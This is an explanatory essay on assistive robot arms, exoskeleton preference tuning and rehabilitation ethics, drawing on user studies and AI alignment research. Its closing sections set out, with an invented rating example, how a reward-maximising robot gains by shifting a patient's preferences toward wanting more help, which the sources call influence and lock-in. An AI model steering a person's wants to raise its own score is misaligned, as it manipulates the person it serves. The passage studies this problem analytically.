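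Setionago also says that users felt less in control with full automation. The overall difference in positive feelings of agency across the three modes was barely significant (p = 0.046), and no two modes differed significantly from each other. Douglas and colleagues caution that their results come from healthy people and one combination of devices.

Two case studies show that help can work and still irritate. *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, by Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall, presents software for sip-and-puff users that checks for commands likely to cause a collision and treats them as slips. If the software can confidently infer the command the person meant, it substitutes that command. Otherwise, it blocks the movement. It first learns which slips a person tends to make by recording their breaths in response to prompts.

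Two people with spinal cord injuries each moved a cup from a shelf to a table twice with this help and twice without. The arm hit things in three of the four attempts without help and in none with it. The second participant's times fell from about eight minutes without help to just under six with it, though he succeeded only once in each condition. Both participants nevertheless saw the robot as obstructive. The software was cautious, and they did not always understand why it had stopped them, so a prevented collision may have seemed like a malfunction.

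Differences in how hard it is to give each command may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. People who can use a joystick can steer easily, and many enjoy it. For people who steer with breaths, or with brain signals that the software often misreads, each extra decision takes time and may go wrong, so letting the robot decide is more attractive. No study here varied the input device and the automation separately in the same disabled users, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, the man's choice of α will also change as he gets better at steering.

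### Does help cost users their skill?

Kim and colleagues report that by the end of the three-week study, users in the manual group needed less time and fewer commands than at the start, and their completion times were comparable with the automatic group's. The automatic group became more consistent. A comparison of the two modes on the first day would therefore have shown a bigger advantage for automation than one made in the third week.

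Studies that measure preference in one visit may miss how it changes with use. The participants who made popcorn had half an hour of joystick training, and Gopinath's participants settled on a setting within minutes. A beginner may choose a lot of help because steering is hard, then need less of it a month later. A beginner may also choose the joystick because it is new, then tire of using it to open the refrigerator every morning.

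He is learning to steer a machine, which is a different skill from the one that therapy tries to restore. If the software always steers, he may never learn this skill or may slowly forget it. He can manage without it while the software works, but he needs it when the software does not recognise an object, when the camera is blocked or when he wants to do something that nobody programmed, such as nudging a cat off the table.

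Cristina Urdiales, Manuel Fernández-Carmona and colleagues have tried to protect such skills in people who use powered wheelchairs. Their systems adjust the help to how well the person is driving, so that people keep using the ability they have. According to Nejati Javaremi and Argall, one of these systems triggers help based on a profile of the driver's skill, which measures how smoothly and directly the person drives.

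A simple invented version shows how this could work. The software scores the user's command and its own from 0 to 1 and weights each by its score:

α = robot's score / (robot's score + user's score)

If the robot scores 0.9 and the user scores 0.3, α is 0.75. If practice raises the user's score to 0.9, α drops to 0.5. The robot helps less as the user improves, much as in assist-as-needed therapy, and the user doesn't have to ask for the change. But α stays above zero as long as the robot's score does, so even an excellent driver shares control with the robot.

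The scores also reflect a particular idea of good driving. If a man swings across the corridor to greet a neighbour, a controller that favours direct routes would steer him back towards the lift. Pain or fatigue would also lower his score, but then he might want the extra help. The software has the same problem as a therapy robot that infers capability from behaviour.

The driver may also come to rely on the help without the score reflecting it. If the software scores the chair's movement, its own corrections make the driving look smoother than it was, so it has to score the joystick signal before any blending. Nejati Javaremi and Argall mention another wheelchair system, which models each driver with a neural network. It needs a lot of new data whenever the driver's skill or surroundings change, so it would be slow to detect learning or decline.

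In 2020, Du and colleagues described an assistant in *AvE*, short for "assistance via empowerment", that tries to increase a person's influence on what happens next without having to work out what the person wants. Researchers call this influence empowerment. Formally, it is the greatest amount of information that the person's actions can carry about the later state of the world. When the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can bring about.

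Suppose a man can reach four objects on a table, and a box blocks another four. If the robot moves the box, he can reach all eight, and his empowerment rises from log₂ 4 = 2 bits to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The robot does not have to guess which object he wants. A robot that inferred the wrong goal might carry him towards the cup when he wanted the letter. Du and colleagues tried a simplified measure of empowerment with people in a simulated steering task.

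A user may want one cup brought nearer rather than eight objects within reach, and a robot that only increases his options might not finish the job. Empowerment also doesn't necessarily protect his skill. If the calculation includes what he can achieve with the robot's help, a robot that does all the steering can score very well while he forgets how to steer. To protect his skill, the designers would have to count what he could do with the help switched off.

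None of the user studies described here measured that. They compared people with and without assistance, or let them choose it, but did not give people weeks of assistance and then take it away. Kim's study came close, with one group practising steering for three weeks while the other practised clicking on a picture. If the groups had then swapped modes for a fourth week, the study would have shown how much of the first group's steering skill the second group had not developed, and each person could have said which mode they would rather take home.

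## What does an exoskeleton learn from its wearer's preferences?

The older woman's hip exoskeleton has no joystick. Its motors turn her thighs in every stride according to a torque profile, a curve that sets how much turning force the device applies at each moment. A profile that helps one person may push against another's leg, so hers has to suit her. Researchers can search for the profile that makes her use the least energy, or they can let her choose the one she likes best. If both methods led to the same profile, researchers could just ask her and wouldn't need to measure her energy use.

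### Tuning by measured energy

Human-in-the-loop optimisation repeats a short cycle. The software sets a profile, the wearer walks with it, instruments measure her response, and the software uses all the results so far to pick the next profile. When the target is metabolic cost, the instruments measure her breathing.

In a 2017 study, Zhang and colleagues used this cycle to tune the size of the peak torque, its timing, and how quickly the torque rose and fell. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used an evolution strategy. This strategy tries a batch of torque profiles and centres the next batch on the ones with which the wearer used the least energy.

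Breathing takes minutes to reflect a change in effort, so each profile needs a long trial. Software can shorten the trial by fitting a curve to the first two minutes and predicting where energy use will settle. Medrano, Thomas and Rouse (2022), in *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?*, used this method and cite an error of about 2%. At two minutes each, testing 30 profiles still takes an hour of walking, which is hard for someone who tires easily.

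The wearer may also care about things other than energy. A profile that saves her a lot of energy may pull at an awkward moment or make her feel unsteady, and there is no agreed way to weigh unsteadiness against energy saved.

### Learning from pairs of profiles

The alternative is to let her try two profiles and say which she prefers. The software assumes that each profile x has a utility f(x), a hidden number for how much she likes it. Her impression on a particular walk is this utility plus a random error with standard deviation σ. A comparison involves two such errors, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2·σ. The probability that she prefers x to y is therefore

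P(x preferred to y) = Φ((f(x) − f(y)) / (√2·σ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Gap in utility | Chance that she picks the better profile |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Half of σ | 64% |
| σ | 76% |
| 2σ | 92% |
| 3σ | 98% |

A profile that is better by one σ thus loses about one comparison in four, so the software cannot treat any single answer as final. Suppose the software starts with equal probabilities that she prefers early or late help, with a gap of one σ either way. If she picks early help once, the probability that she really prefers it rises to 76%. If she picks early help again, it rises to 91%, but if she picks late help the second time, it falls back to 50%.

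The software can also learn about profiles she has never tried. Liu and colleagues assume that similar profiles have similar utilities, with a resemblance that fades as

exp(−θ·d²)

where d is the distance between two profiles' settings and θ controls how fast the resemblance fades. A vote for a peak at 15% of the stride therefore also raises the estimate for a peak at 16%, and hardly affects the estimate for one at 40%.

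The formula uses only differences in utility, so adding ten to f for every profile would leave all the probabilities the same. Her choices can therefore show which profile she likes best, but not whether she likes any of them, unless walking without the device is one of the options. They also don't show her reasons, so the software may treat a limit of her body as a matter of taste, much as a robot can mistake a weak arm for a dislike of effort.

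### Choosing the next pair

Liu and colleagues describe a hip profile with six numbers, the time and torque at three points on the curve. With ten possible values for each number, there would be a million profiles. The wearer can compare perhaps 20 pairs before getting tired or bored, so the software has to choose the pairs well.

For every candidate profile, the model gives an estimated utility m(x) and an uncertainty c(x). The software ranks the candidates by

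score = m(x) + √β·c(x)

The software chooses a pair of profiles by picking the best candidate twice, once with a larger β and once with a smaller one. A larger β favours profiles that the software has little information about, while a smaller β favours those that already look good.

| Profile | Estimated utility | Uncertainty | Score with √β = 1.5 | Score with √β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
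| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.40 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.26 |

She would next compare B, a little-known profile that might be excellent, with A, the current favourite. C is not worth her time, because even an optimistic guess puts it below A.

β shrinks after each round, so that the software explores less as it learns more. But it shrinks by only 1% a round, which leaves √β about 10% smaller after 20 rounds. Most of the narrowing comes from the pool of candidates. The software draws 90% of them from around the profiles with the highest estimated utility and the rest at random, in case the best profile is somewhere else. All of them stay within safety limits that the researchers set beforehand.

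### Finding a favourite

Wearers can also find their preferred settings themselves. Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) gave people an ankle exoskeleton and a touch screen with a blank grid. One axis controlled the torque and the other controlled its timing, but nobody told the wearers this. First-time wearers took about a minute and 45 seconds on average to choose a setting, according to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings*. Their height and weight did not predict their choices. These choices were also repeatable, according to Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*.

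Schäfer and colleagues had 11 first-time wearers tune a hip exoskeleton themselves, using a thumbstick to adjust four timings while the peak torque stayed at 12 newton-metres. Tuning took about 11 minutes on average, roughly a quarter of the time an earlier energy-based method needed for two settings. The wearers' preferred timings varied widely, by up to 22.5% of a stride. Most people tried no more than 36 combinations, but one tried 111, spending about six seconds on each.

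People searching alone are not very systematic. They changed one timing at a time in 97.5% of cases, and some explored only one side of the starting value. Everyone started from the same profile, so a favourite close to it could partly reflect that starting point.

Lee and colleagues (2023) used software to search for ankle exoskeleton settings, with wearers choosing between pairs of them. They first trained a model on other people's choices, then adapted it to each new wearer. According to Liu and colleagues, this took 50 rounds for four settings. Training beforehand takes time with other volunteers, and it helps a new wearer only if her preferences resemble theirs. An older woman's preferences might have little in common with those of the healthy young adults who take part in most of these studies.

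Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, did not use such training. Eight healthy adults each made 12 comparisons among 40 randomly generated hip profiles, walking for 20 seconds with each option. Each search took about nine minutes of walking, excluding the time spent answering.

The speed comes partly from a simple model of utility. Ramella and colleagues use a weighted sum of six features of the profile, such as peak torque and peak time, and the software learns the weights. In such a sum, a later peak is either always better or always worse, so the model cannot represent a wearer who prefers a peak in the middle of the range, as one would expect people to.

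Afterwards, participants still preferred their chosen profile to an altered version of it. But the alterations were large, with peak torque changing by 2 newton-metres out of an available range of only 3. The test therefore shows that people could recognise a big change for the worse, but it doesn't show that the software had found their exact favourite.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on five healthy people in their twenties, with 20 comparisons at each of three walking speeds. The wearers then compared the tuned profile with random ones and chose the tuned profile 90.7% of the time, a figure Liu and colleagues call validation accuracy. That would be 136 of 150 choices if everyone made five in each of two sessions at every speed.

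By the formula above, a success rate of 90.7% corresponds to an average gap of about 1.9σ between the tuned profile and a random one. As the formula predicts, people chose the tuned profile less often when the random one resembled it. But a random profile is easy to beat, and the success rate doesn't show how far the tuned profile falls short of the best one, which nobody knows.

### Preferences that change with experience

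In Ingraham's study, first-time wearers chose more assistance as they got used to the device, and people already familiar with exoskeletons chose much more than the first-time wearers. The difference between the groups could mean that people who work with exoskeletons liked strong assistance to begin with. Such a prior preference doesn't explain the increase among first-time wearers as easily, because the same people changed their choices over time.

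This is a problem for software that learns from paired comparisons, because the formula assumes that f stays the same. A preference for gentle help in the first minute counts as much as a preference for strong help in the twentieth. The software then averages the two and may settle on a profile that she never liked, or one that will no longer suit her by the following week.

How soon a wearer's preferences settle probably depends on how soon she learns to walk with the device, and the evidence on learning time is mixed. *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control* reports that energy use with a powered hip exoskeleton hardly changed after the first ten minutes. Lee and Mombaur (2026), in *Identifying the Key Biomechanical Features of Movement Adaptation during Exoskeleton-Assisted Locomotion*, followed nine first-time wearers of an ankle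 exoskeleton for 25 minutes and found that many people's energy use had not settled by the end. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which people's energy use kept falling with practice until they had walked for about 109 minutes over several days.

If the slower estimates are right, a profile tuned in one visit is only a first guess. A two-minute method would then have an advantage over an hour-long one, because the wearer could repeat it at home every few weeks.

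### Do people prefer the profiles that save energy?

People do save energy with the profiles they prefer, but the size of the saving depends on the comparison. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues report a saving of 14.5 to 15.4% over "unassisted walking", which means walking with the exoskeleton switched off. That takes more energy than walking without the device, because the device is heavy. Compared with no device, the saving was 8.6 to 13.0%. These figures come from two or three people on a treadmill. On an 800-metre outdoor route, the saving compared with no device was 4.5%.

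An exoskeleton can produce savings of this size without learning anyone's preferences. Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained a hip exoskeleton's controller entirely in simulation and used it on eight healthy adults without tuning it to any of them (*Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human–Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation*).

| Study | Source of the hip assistance | Saving compared with the device switched off | Saving compared with no device |
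|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The wearer's choices between pairs | 14.5–15.4% | 8.6–13.0% |
| Schäfer and colleagues | The wearer's own tuning | 16.6% | 13.1% (estimated from the device's weight) |
| Yuan and colleagues | Simulation, the same for everyone | 19.7% | 9.1% |

The devices and their motors differ too much to rank. But the table does show that a preferred profile can save energy simply because it is reasonable, even if the wearer's choices had nothing to do with energy. To show that the choices mattered, a study would have to compare each person's favourite with a standard profile. Liu and colleagues came closest by comparing tuned profiles with random ones in two people. Peak muscle activity at two speeds was 19.0% and 22.8% higher with the random profiles, but they did not report energy use for that comparison.

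Schäfer and colleagues shifted the timings of each wearer's favourite profile by 4% or 8% of a stride, and energy use did not change significantly. If the wearers had been searching for the lowest energy use, they would have had little to guide them. They must have chosen among these nearby profiles on some other basis, or more or less arbitrarily.

Wearers' preferences may reflect how it feels when the motor works against the leg. Of the four timings, people agreed most closely on when the motor should stop pushing the thigh back and start pulling it forward. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that a torque in the wrong direction is easier to feel than a peak that comes slightly early. Ramella's participants also favoured profiles in which the motors wasted less power opposing the leg.

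To find out whether the profile people prefer is also the one that takes the least energy to walk with, researchers need to measure both in the same people. Young, Foss and colleagues (2017) did this in *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, with ten people and a hip exoskeleton driven by compressed air. The exoskeleton gave a burst of assistance that pulled the thigh forward or pushed it back, at one of four moments in the stride for each direction, making eight conditions. People walked for ten minutes in each condition and in a ninth with the power off. During each one, they indicated whether they preferred it to the one before.

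Preference had no detectable relation to energy use (p = 0.752). Nine of the ten people preferred help with pulling the thigh forward, although help with pushing it back tended to save more energy. Six people used less energy with the best-timed backward push than with the best-timed forward pull, so at least five preferred the kind of help that, at its best, saved them less. When the choice was between help and no help, preference and energy saving usually agreed.

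The study is a limited test because each person compared only consecutive conditions, up to ten minutes apart, and never picked an overall favourite. Many of the energy differences were also small enough that measurement error could have reversed them. A stronger test would measure which profile uses the least energy for each wearer, identify her favourite through comparisons, and then have her walk with both without knowing which was which.

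*A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control* compared a hip controller that followed wearers' muscle signals with one that applied the same torque at every step. Wearers did not necessarily prefer the controller with which they used less energy. Most felt that the muscle-driven controller had better timing and helped more, but some disliked not knowing exactly what it would do next. An older woman who is afraid of falling might accept using much more energy if it made each step predictable.

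### Can a wearer feel the saving?

A wearer might fail to choose the energy-saving profile because she cares more about other things, or because she cannot tell which profile it is. Medrano, Thomas and Rouse tested the second possibility with ten people in ankle exoskeletons. The assistance changed at random every two minutes, and after each change the wearer signalled whether the exertion was higher than before. Most made at least 100 judgements over several days.

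On average, energy use had to change by 22.7% before people judged the direction of the change correctly 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the study's equation, a person with this average threshold would judge a 14% saving correctly about 66% of the time and a 5% saving about 56% of the time. Two reasonable profiles often differ by less than 5%. In the preference model, a 56% success rate corresponds to a utility gap of a fifth of σ, so even a wearer who cared only about energy would choose between such profiles almost at random.

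People varied widely around the average, and the question was about exertion over two minutes. An energy saving that nobody notices in two minutes may become obvious after a long climb. People may also respond to energy use without being aware of it. Medrano and colleagues cite evidence that walkers settle on the step width that uses the least energy, and that exoskeleton wearers can learn an unusual gait when it saves energy. But people make these adjustments by walking, and their answers about which profile feels better may not reflect them.

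Medrano, Thomas and two colleagues later tried to measure how much an exoskeleton's help was worth to people, taking its weight and discomfort into account. In *The economic value of augmentative exoskeletons and their assistance* (2023), sixteen people walked uphill and sold their walking time at auction in two-minute blocks. The lowest bidder had to walk and was paid the second-lowest bid, so nobody had a reason to bid more or less than the lowest pay they would accept for walking.

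Ankle assistance by itself raised the value of walking by 33.8%, and wearing the device without power lowered it by 31.8%. The combined effect was 5.8%, which was not significantly different from zero. Some people gained a lot from the device, and others would have needed extra pay to wear it. The software that compares pairs of profiles would not show whether a person prefers to walk without the exoskeleton, because all of its options involve wearing it.

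### Less work per step, or more steps

All these preferences concern the next few minutes. *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* notes that nobody knows whether people with prostheses prefer settings that are good for them in the long term. The same is true of the older woman, who may use the exoskeleton to walk farther or to let her legs do less work.

Liu and colleagues found that assistance lowered thigh muscle activity over a stride by 26.7% at 1 metre per second, compared with walking without the device. At that speed, she would have to take roughly 36% more strides a day for her thigh muscles to do as much as before. At 0.6 metres per second, where the reduction was 6.7%, she would need about 7% more. The measurements come from a few young adults, and the calculation counts all muscle activity as equal. If her muscles stay strong only when they sometimes work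 hard, extra easy strides would not make up for the missing effort, though they could still benefit her heart and mood.

Assistance can increase how much a person does. *Ankle Exoskeleton Assistance Increases Six-Minute Walk Test Performance in Cerebral Palsy* (Conner, Orekhov and Lerner, 2021) tested children and young adults with cerebral palsy, which impairs movement from early childhood. With powered ankle assistance, they walked 42 metres further in six minutes than without the device, and their walking efficiency did not change. If each metre took as much energy as before, they were working harder rather than saving their strength. But a walking test encourages people to go as far as they can, which everyday walking does not.

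There is also some evidence that patients don't always use all the help available. In *The effects of powered ankle-foot orthoses on joint kinematics and muscle activation*, two people with incomplete spinal cord injury learned to control their ankle assistance with push-buttons. They used about 17% less peak torque than when a therapist controlled it. They may have wanted to do more of the work, or found it hard to press the buttons at the right moment, as did three others who never mastered them.

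Wearing an exoskeleton for weeks doesn't necessarily make people weaker. In a study by Martini and colleagues, older volunteers used less energy for treadmill walking after four weeks of training with a hip exoskeleton. But supervised training sessions differ from wearing a device to the shops every day for a year. To learn the effects of daily wear, researchers would need to count a wearer's steps for months, during periods with and without the device at home, and test her strength and walking with it off.

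### When added effort is the treatment

Some exoskeletons are designed to make walking harder. In *Wearable Adaptive Resistance Training Improves Ankle Strength, Walking Efficiency and Mobility*, Conner, Remec and colleagues (2020) had six young people with cerebral palsy walk with a device that resisted the ankle, in ten 20-minute sessions over four weeks. Their strength, efficiency and mobility improved, but this was a small pilot trial in which everyone had the same training, so practice alone could account for some of the improvement.

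*Ankle resistance with a unilateral soft exosuit increases plantarflexor effort during pushoff* notes that when the force on one joint is too high, people may rely on their other joints instead, so the ankle does not get the exercise the resistance was meant to provide. A follow-up study of people after stroke, *Ankle-targeted exosuit resistance increases paretic propulsion in people post-stroke*, tested several levels of resistance. The hypothesis was that higher forces would bring larger gains in push-off but also make the hip, the knee and the stronger leg work more.

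The dual-mode ankle exoskeleton for older adults can both assist and resist its wearer. Its assistance is meant for long walks and was tested over 30 minutes without a break, while its resistance is meant for short, intense exercise and was tested in one-minute bouts. With such a device, the older woman could train her calves for ten minutes in the morning and have help on the way to the shops. Which setting she prefers depends on what she is about to do.

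Software that learns from paired comparisons could easily get this wrong. If she is asked during training which of two levels of resistance feels better, she will probably choose the lower one, and after enough rounds the software will have removed the resistance. If she is asked which level she would rather train with, she may choose the higher one. The formula is the same for both questions, but f stands for comfort in the first and for what she hopes to gain in the second.

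Liu and colleagues suggest that in rehabilitation the software could learn from both patients' feedback and clinicians' evaluations. But when a wearer has no preference between two profiles, their method records one vote for each. If a patient voted for less resistance and her therapist voted for more, the software would receive the same two votes and treat their disagreement as a lack of preference.

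## Who should decide when preference and long-term interest conflict?

When a patient wants less resistance from a therapy robot and her therapist wants more, who should decide depends on what they disagree about. Sometimes the conflict is really between the patient's own goal and what she wants in the moment. For example, she might say on Monday that she wants to put a cup on the kitchen shelf without help, then ask the robot to support more of her arm's weight forty minutes into Wednesday's session.

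In other cases, the patient and the clinician want different things. *Goal setting in stroke rehabilitation* lists walking twenty metres and attending a concert with a loved one as examples of goals. Suppose a patient wants to go to the concert and is happy to go in a wheelchair. Her physiotherapist wants her to walk the twenty metres, so he sets the gait robot to give little help.

A patient may also have firmly decided to put comfort ahead of recovery. For example, a man who had a stroke four years ago and has completed two courses of therapy may know that more practice might improve his arm. He may still have decided that he would rather let a robot lift it and spend his afternoons on something else.

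Only the woman's conflict can be resolved by appealing to the person's own aims. The request and the goal are both hers, and she can say which matters more. The concertgoer's aims already favour the wheelchair, so the physiotherapist needs some other reason to insist on walking. The man has no further aim that anyone could hold him to, so whoever overrides him must claim to know better than he does what is good for him.

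A robot may be unable to tell whether a patient who asks for more help every day for six weeks is tired every day or has stopped caring about the shelf.

### Following the current choice

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, defend the user's right to choose. They wrote their ethical framework for a project that adapted the humanoid robot Care-O-bot as a home companion for frail older people. The framework has six values: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. They argue that autonomy should normally take priority when these values conflict.

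Sorell and Draper argue that older people who can still make decisions deserve the same freedom as younger adults to take risks, make mistakes and live with the results. If a woman would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, the robot should let her get up, and she should be able to switch off its reminders. They make an exception for serious harm. A robot should refuse a request to drop someone from a balcony, partly because it cannot tell whether the person is competent to make it.

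This position suits therapy in one respect, because the patient feels the pain and exhaustion, and a robot estimates both poorly. But the exception for serious harm works best when the harm is sudden. Extra help on any one Wednesday does the patient almost no harm, so no single request is dangerous enough to refuse, even though a year of them might leave her unable to reach the shelf.

Respecting autonomy also doesn't always mean following the latest request. Sorell and Draper define autonomy as the ability to set goals in life and choose the means to them. By that definition, the woman exercised her autonomy on Monday as well as Wednesday.

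### Following considered goals

A robot could therefore give more weight to what she decided when she was rested and had time to think. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to people's values, offers an argument for this. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the common assumption that a system serves a person by satisfying her preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so a request is evidence of what someone cares about. A good assistant therefore treats requests as evidence of a person's values, which can take priority over what she asks for in the moment.

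One version of this idea is to follow the person's informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more. If the woman withdraws her request after learning how much the robot is already lifting, nobody has overruled her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, because people's preferences can change without their learning anything. She may come to care less about the shelf, in which case her old goal is no better informed than her new one. Preferences also adapt to what is available, so the man may have given up on his arm because the therapy he was offered was poor.

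Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore judge a system by standards that fit its role. The wheelchair-mounted arm, whose role is to fetch the cup, could then comply with a request to lift more, while the therapy robot could question the same request. Roles are less clear for a machine that does several jobs. Sorell and Draper point out that a servant usually obeys, whereas a nurse has her own ideas about how much help to give, and that the Care-O-bot resembles both. If it refused to fetch a user's slippers, she would need to know which role it was playing.

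Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate the standards for each role, but in rehabilitation, clinicians have usually had the larger say.

### Letting the therapist set limits

The best argument for letting the therapist decide is that she can see things the patient cannot. She may notice that the patient has begun to slack or is straining a shoulder, and she has watched many other people recover. According to *Test of the Rehabilitation Goal Screening (ReGoS) Tool to Support Decision Making*, a patient's expectations may contradict the professional's estimate of what is realistic. The paper recommends that the two negotiate through shared decision-making, agreeing on a goal and on how to measure success.

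The therapist's knowledge gives her more authority over how to pursue a goal than over which goal to pursue. She can estimate how much practice reaching the shelf is likely to require, but not whether it is worth the patient's time. Sorell and Draper note, however, that physiotherapy often involves coaxing, persuading and even "paternalistically" coercing patients into repeating movements.

*Goal setting in stroke rehabilitation* reports that guidelines strongly advocate setting goals together, but clinics don't routinely do it. A review cited in *Patient-centered goal-setting in stroke rehabilitation* found that patients were often unsure of their role, while professionals took a more positive view of how well they collaborated. In *Patient-centred goal setting using functional outcome measures in geriatric rehabilitation*, patients said that professionals mainly set the goals. One 78-year-old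 man recalled a physical therapist announcing proudly that "we made it even harder", although he could not see the purpose. A robot that adjusts the difficulty after every reach could give a patient the same experience many times in one session.

Full control would not suit every patient either. Some patients in the same study wanted to start from their own ideas, while others preferred the professional to propose goals that they could accept or reject. Clinicians quoted in *Developing tailored theoretically informed goal-setting interventions for rehabilitation services* doubted the value of setting goals soon after admission, and found goal-setting difficult with people who had cognitive or communication impairments. The case for letting a therapist decide is strongest for patients who cannot yet form or express a goal. Sorell and Draper's framework does not cover these patients, because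 it assumes the user can make decisions.

Disability scholars raise a deeper objection to the goal itself. In 1993, Michael Oliver asked what was so wonderful about walking, and criticised rehabilitation for treating walking as a purely technical problem. Gibson, a physiotherapist, develops the point in *The Politics of Walking*. She reports that preschool children with disabilities in Canada routinely receive intensive standing and walking therapy two or three times a week, although some will never walk well enough for it to be useful. The system may leave little room for individual decisions about treatment.

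In Gibson's research, children with cerebral palsy considered the energy required, the activity, the surroundings and their own preferences when choosing whether to walk, crawl or use a wheelchair. A decision to move the easier way can therefore be as carefully thought out as a decision to move the harder way. But children over 11 also said it was important that their peers saw them as able to walk. Gibson attributes this partly to years of rehabilitation that presented not walking as a problem to fix. If we doubt the man's wish for comfort because his circumstances shaped it, we should also doubt a wish to recover that grew out of stigma.

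Shakespeare, Cooper and colleagues (2018), in *Rehabilitation as a Disability Equality Issue*, warn against rejecting rehabilitation altogether and argue that access to it is a matter of equality. One author experienced childhood physiotherapy as more intrusive than her mild impairment. Another found that physiotherapy after a spinal cord injury restored abilities he needed to take part in social life. One woman they interviewed, who had multiple sclerosis, had fought for years to get services and then felt that the services treated her as a category with set treatments.

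Her experience suggests that a clinic can fail someone by withholding therapy or by choosing its goals for them. Designers of a therapy robot can reasonably start by assuming that its user wants to recover, since she came for therapy. They have less reason to assume this about someone using a robot at home.

### Binding oneself in advance

The patient could also settle the matter before Wednesday by telling the robot on Monday never to carry more than half of the load, even if she begs. In a similar example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), Alice asks an AI assistant to help her become healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

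This arrangement is attractive because nobody else sets the limit. She knows how she behaves when she is tired and uses that knowledge to protect her goal. Sorell and Draper come close to this view. They suggest that whether a robot may hold someone to a rehabilitation programme could depend on what she agreed to when it entered her home. With such an agreement, the robot might refuse to do things she could reasonably do for herself.

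But on Wednesday she may know something she didn't know on Monday, such as how much the exercise hurts. Delaying changes to the limit would solve part of this problem. She could ask for a change whenever she liked, but it would take effect at the next session, which would give a passing wish time to fade while still letting her act on a new goal. The limit should also expire after a few weeks, and it should never stop her from ending a session.

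Binding does not help the concertgoer or the man, because neither wants to be bound. It also assumes that the robot did not create the wish it is now refusing.

### When help changes how much help she wants

If being helped makes a patient want more help, a robot that tries to satisfy her can do so either by giving her what she wants or by changing what she wants.

Carroll and colleagues describe this problem by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts step by step. In the ordinary model, a single reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the move from situation s to situation s′ after action a. Their version has a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule for what happens next becomes

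T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability that action a leads to situation s′ and state of mind θ′. The robot's actions can therefore change the scale on which she rates them.

For each θ, some policy (a plan for choosing actions) gives the highest expected total of R_θ. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best for every θ that she could reach.

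In an invented example, a patient rates each session out of ten, and her rating depends on whether she is eager to practise or used to being helped.

| Her state of mind | Little help | Much help |
|---|---|---|
| Eager to practise | 6 | 3 |
| Used to help | 1 | 9 |

She starts a session eager if the previous one gave her little help, and used to help if it gave her much. The problem is ambiguous because, in every session, she would want little help when eager and much help when used to it. The next table gives the totals over ten sessions if she starts out eager.

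| Ratings that count | Little help every time | Much help every time |
|---|---|---|
| Those she gives at each session | 60 | 84 |
| Those of her state of mind at the start | 60 | 30 |
| Those of her state of mind at the end | 60 | 90 |

A robot that adds up a patient's ratings as she gives them will get her used to being helped. It loses 3 points in the first session and gains 3 in every later one, so it comes out ahead from the third session onwards. By then she is truly satisfied, although she would have objected when she arrived for the first session. Judging every session by her final state of mind gives the robot an even stronger incentive to change her.

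Judging by the patient's initial state of mind protects her if she starts out eager. But if she is already used to help when she starts with the robot, perhaps after weeks of having everything done for her, the same rule favors giving her a lot of help permanently, by 90 points to 10. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. A patient who sets a limit in advance is also choosing to be judged by her initial state of mind, so the limit should expire.

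A robot that planned only one session ahead would leave the eager patient as she was, because 6 is more than 3. But planning over a short period doesn't always prevent harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues show that some kinds of influence bring immediate reward and do their harm later, as clickbait does. A robot that finishes a difficult reach for a patient may similarly get a good rating within seconds.

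They also propose a more cautious rule, under which the system may act only in ways that the person would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing, in every state of mind they could reach. In the example, each session that switches from little help to much lowers the eager patient's score by 3 points and raises the other's by 8. Any change from the starting policy therefore makes one of them worse off, so the robot must keep to whatever counts as doing nothing. For a machine that is already holding her arm, doing nothing could mean little help, much help or no robot at all. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

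We also can't tell from the numbers which changes are bad. Suppose instead that the patient is reluctant at first and rates a hard session at 3, but practice makes her keen and she then rates hard sessions at 9. A robot that brings about this change looks like a good therapist, although the mathematics is the same. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to judge how the change happened, including whether she knew about it and could have refused.

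The example assumes that help changes what people want, whereas the evidence on slacking concerns only how hard they work.

### Putting a price on recovery

Whoever makes the decision, a controller still needs a number. Let a be the robot's share of the work, and suppose that the patient is most comfortable when the robot does 80% of it. Her comfort is

−(a − 0.8)²

and the value of the session for her recovery is

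w(1 − a)

where w sets how much recovery counts against comfort. Adding the two and setting the derivative to zero gives the best share:

a = 0.8 − w/2

The robot does 80% of the work if w is 0, half if w is 0.6, and 20% if w is 1.2. These formulas are illustrative, but a real controller that combined comfort and recovery in one score would need its own value for w.

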